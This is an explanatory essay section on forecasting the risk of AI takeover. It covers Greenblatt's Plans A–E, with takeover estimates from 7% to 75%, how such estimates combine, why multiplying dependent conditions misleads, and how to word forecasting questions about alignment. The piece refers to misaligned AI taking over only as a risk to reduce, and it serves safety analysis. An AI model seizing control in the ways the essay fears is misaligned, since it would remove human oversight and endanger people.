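Carlsmith's estimate combines competition and technical difficulty in the same premises. A forecaster can instead describe several levels of political will and estimate the risk at each, as Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety research group Redwood Research, did in October 2025. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) also includes a Plan E, for a situation in which almost nobody is trying.

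| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years, while AI improves slowly and under control |
| B | The US government secures a lead for safety work | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company is willing to spend its lead on safety | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company has limited computing power and little support | Less than under Plan C |
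| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | Almost none |

Under Plan C, the company would quickly hand over further work to AI systems, even if the arrangement was "janky". Under Plan D, the team would try to get useful research out of its AI systems and prepare for a handover that might be safe. Under Plan E, the priority would be to create more political will.

Greenblatt's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. These figures are one researcher's judgements, because nobody can measure how often each plan would end in a takeover.

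The lead times help show which techniques each plan allows time for. A company following Plan C might have time for the costly method, which adds a delay of about six weeks. The slow method's two years would be available under Plan A, under Plan B only if the lead is long enough, and not under Plan C. How likely a method is to prevent a takeover therefore depends heavily on the plan.

To get an overall risk, a forecaster would also need a probability for each plan:

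P(takeover) = Σ P(plan) × P(takeover | plan)

With Greenblatt's risk estimates for each plan, the total risk must lie between 7% and 75%, whatever the plans' probabilities are. If only Plans A and E were possible, and Plan A had probability q, the total risk would be (75 − 68q)%. If the two plans were equally likely, that would be 41%. Each 10 percentage points of probability moved from Plan E to Plan A would lower the total risk by 6.8 points.

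Greenblatt also told readers that risk is "very elastic to how much people try", according to Transformer. But the difference between his figures doesn't necessarily measure the effect of trying. Governments would be more likely to cooperate if they had seen clear evidence of danger, and the same evidence would help researchers. A world that adopts Plan A may therefore differ from one that follows Plan E in more ways than effort, and forcing Plan A on an unwilling world might not bring the risk down to 7%.

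Greenblatt thinks most effort should go towards Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most, even though the reduction in risk under Plan A is large. A modest improvement in a likely situation can prevent more expected harm than a large improvement in an unlikely one. If there were a 50% chance of being in Plan D's situation, reducing the risk there by 10 points would lower the overall risk by 5 points. Moving 5 percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower it by only 3.4 points.

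A headline that gave only the 7% would be badly misleading because it would leave out the political conditions. The figure is close to David Dalrymple's 5–8% for extinction, but his estimate assumes no further progress on alignment, while the 7% assumes a decade of safety work. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of roughly 15% is for a different proposal that is also called Plan A.

### When multiplying conditions misleads

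Some people who think about AI strategy use a model with three pillars. Researchers have to learn how to align AI, the people who control powerful systems have to make careful decisions about using them, and the organisations able to build such systems have to coordinate. The model helps explain why a research breakthrough might not be enough. Multiplying the pillars' probabilities can mislead, though, because it assumes that they are independent. On that assumption, if each pillar has a 50% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 12.5%.

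That calculation assumes that the pillars are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the world turns out to be competent, in which case each pillar has an 80% chance of success, and a 50% chance that it turns out to be incompetent, in which case each has a 20% chance. Averaged over both cases, every pillar still has a 50% chance. But the chance that all three succeed is now

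(0.5 × 0.8³) + (0.5 × 0.2³) = 26%

This is more than twice the original answer. A government that can tell a good safety argument from a bad one is probably also better than average at negotiating treaties.

The calculation also assumes that every pillar is necessary, but strong success on one can make up for weakness on another. A free method that anyone can use needs very little coordination, and a halt lasting decades could make up for slow research. If any two of the three pillars were enough, three independent 50% chances would give a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe, not 12.5%. Success on a pillar also usually comes in degrees. If a company delayed a dangerous system for six months when a year would have been safer, the delay would still reduce the risk.

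Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer when every condition is necessary and each probability assumes that the previous conditions hold. Even then, the choice of conditions can bias the result. Carlsmith warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to push the total down. If nobody goes above 90% for any premise, the total can't exceed 53% with six premises or 35% with ten. People may also underestimate how much the later premises become more or less likely if the earlier ones are true.

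Including unnecessary conditions makes catastrophe look less likely in Carlsmith's list, which gives conditions for catastrophe, and more likely in the pillars, which are conditions for success. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* rejects the assumption that humanity almost certainly fails unless it achieves several unusual goals. It argues that there is a real chance of avoiding a takeover even if people put in little more effort than they do now. MIRI researchers disagree. The dispute is about which conditions are necessary, so arithmetic can't settle it.

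Carlsmith tried to reduce the bias by restating his argument in several ways, including a version with only three premises:

65% × 35% × 20% = about 5%

He also wrote versions that list conditions for being safe. He made the answers consistent with each other, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that 5% was right. When he used low and high estimates for the original six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. This range shows his uncertainty better than the 5% alone.

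### How should a forecaster word the question?

"Will alignment be solved by 2035?" is a poor question, because Ana and Ben would give different answers even if they expected the same future. A forecaster could replace it with three questions:

- **The method:** By the end of 2035, will researchers know how a willing developer could build superintelligent AI that is safe and useful, at no more than 30% extra cost and with no more than three months' delay?
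- **Adoption:** If they do, will enough frontier developers use the method to prevent a loss of control before 2045, given the laws and treaties likely to exist by then?
- **The remaining danger:** How likely is a loss of control before 2045 if researchers find no such method, and how likely is it if they find one but too few developers use it?

The question about the method includes a cost and a delay so that everyone has the same alignment tax in mind. The question about adoption has to begin with "if the method works" so that people don't count their doubts about the method twice. Asking separately about the remaining danger prevents them from assuming that every failure to solve alignment ends in catastrophe.

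These questions are good for comparing people's views, but they would be hard to bet on. Carlsmith thought his own premises were too imprecise for a prediction market. Before anyone builds a superintelligent system, it is also hard to prove that a method would keep it safe, and after a loss of control there might be nobody left to settle the bets. Forecasters can add narrower questions whose answers people could check in time to act on them. For example, once researchers have proposed a method, a forecaster could ask, "One year from now, will outside evaluators have confirmed that at least four of the five leading American developers used this method to train their most capable model?"
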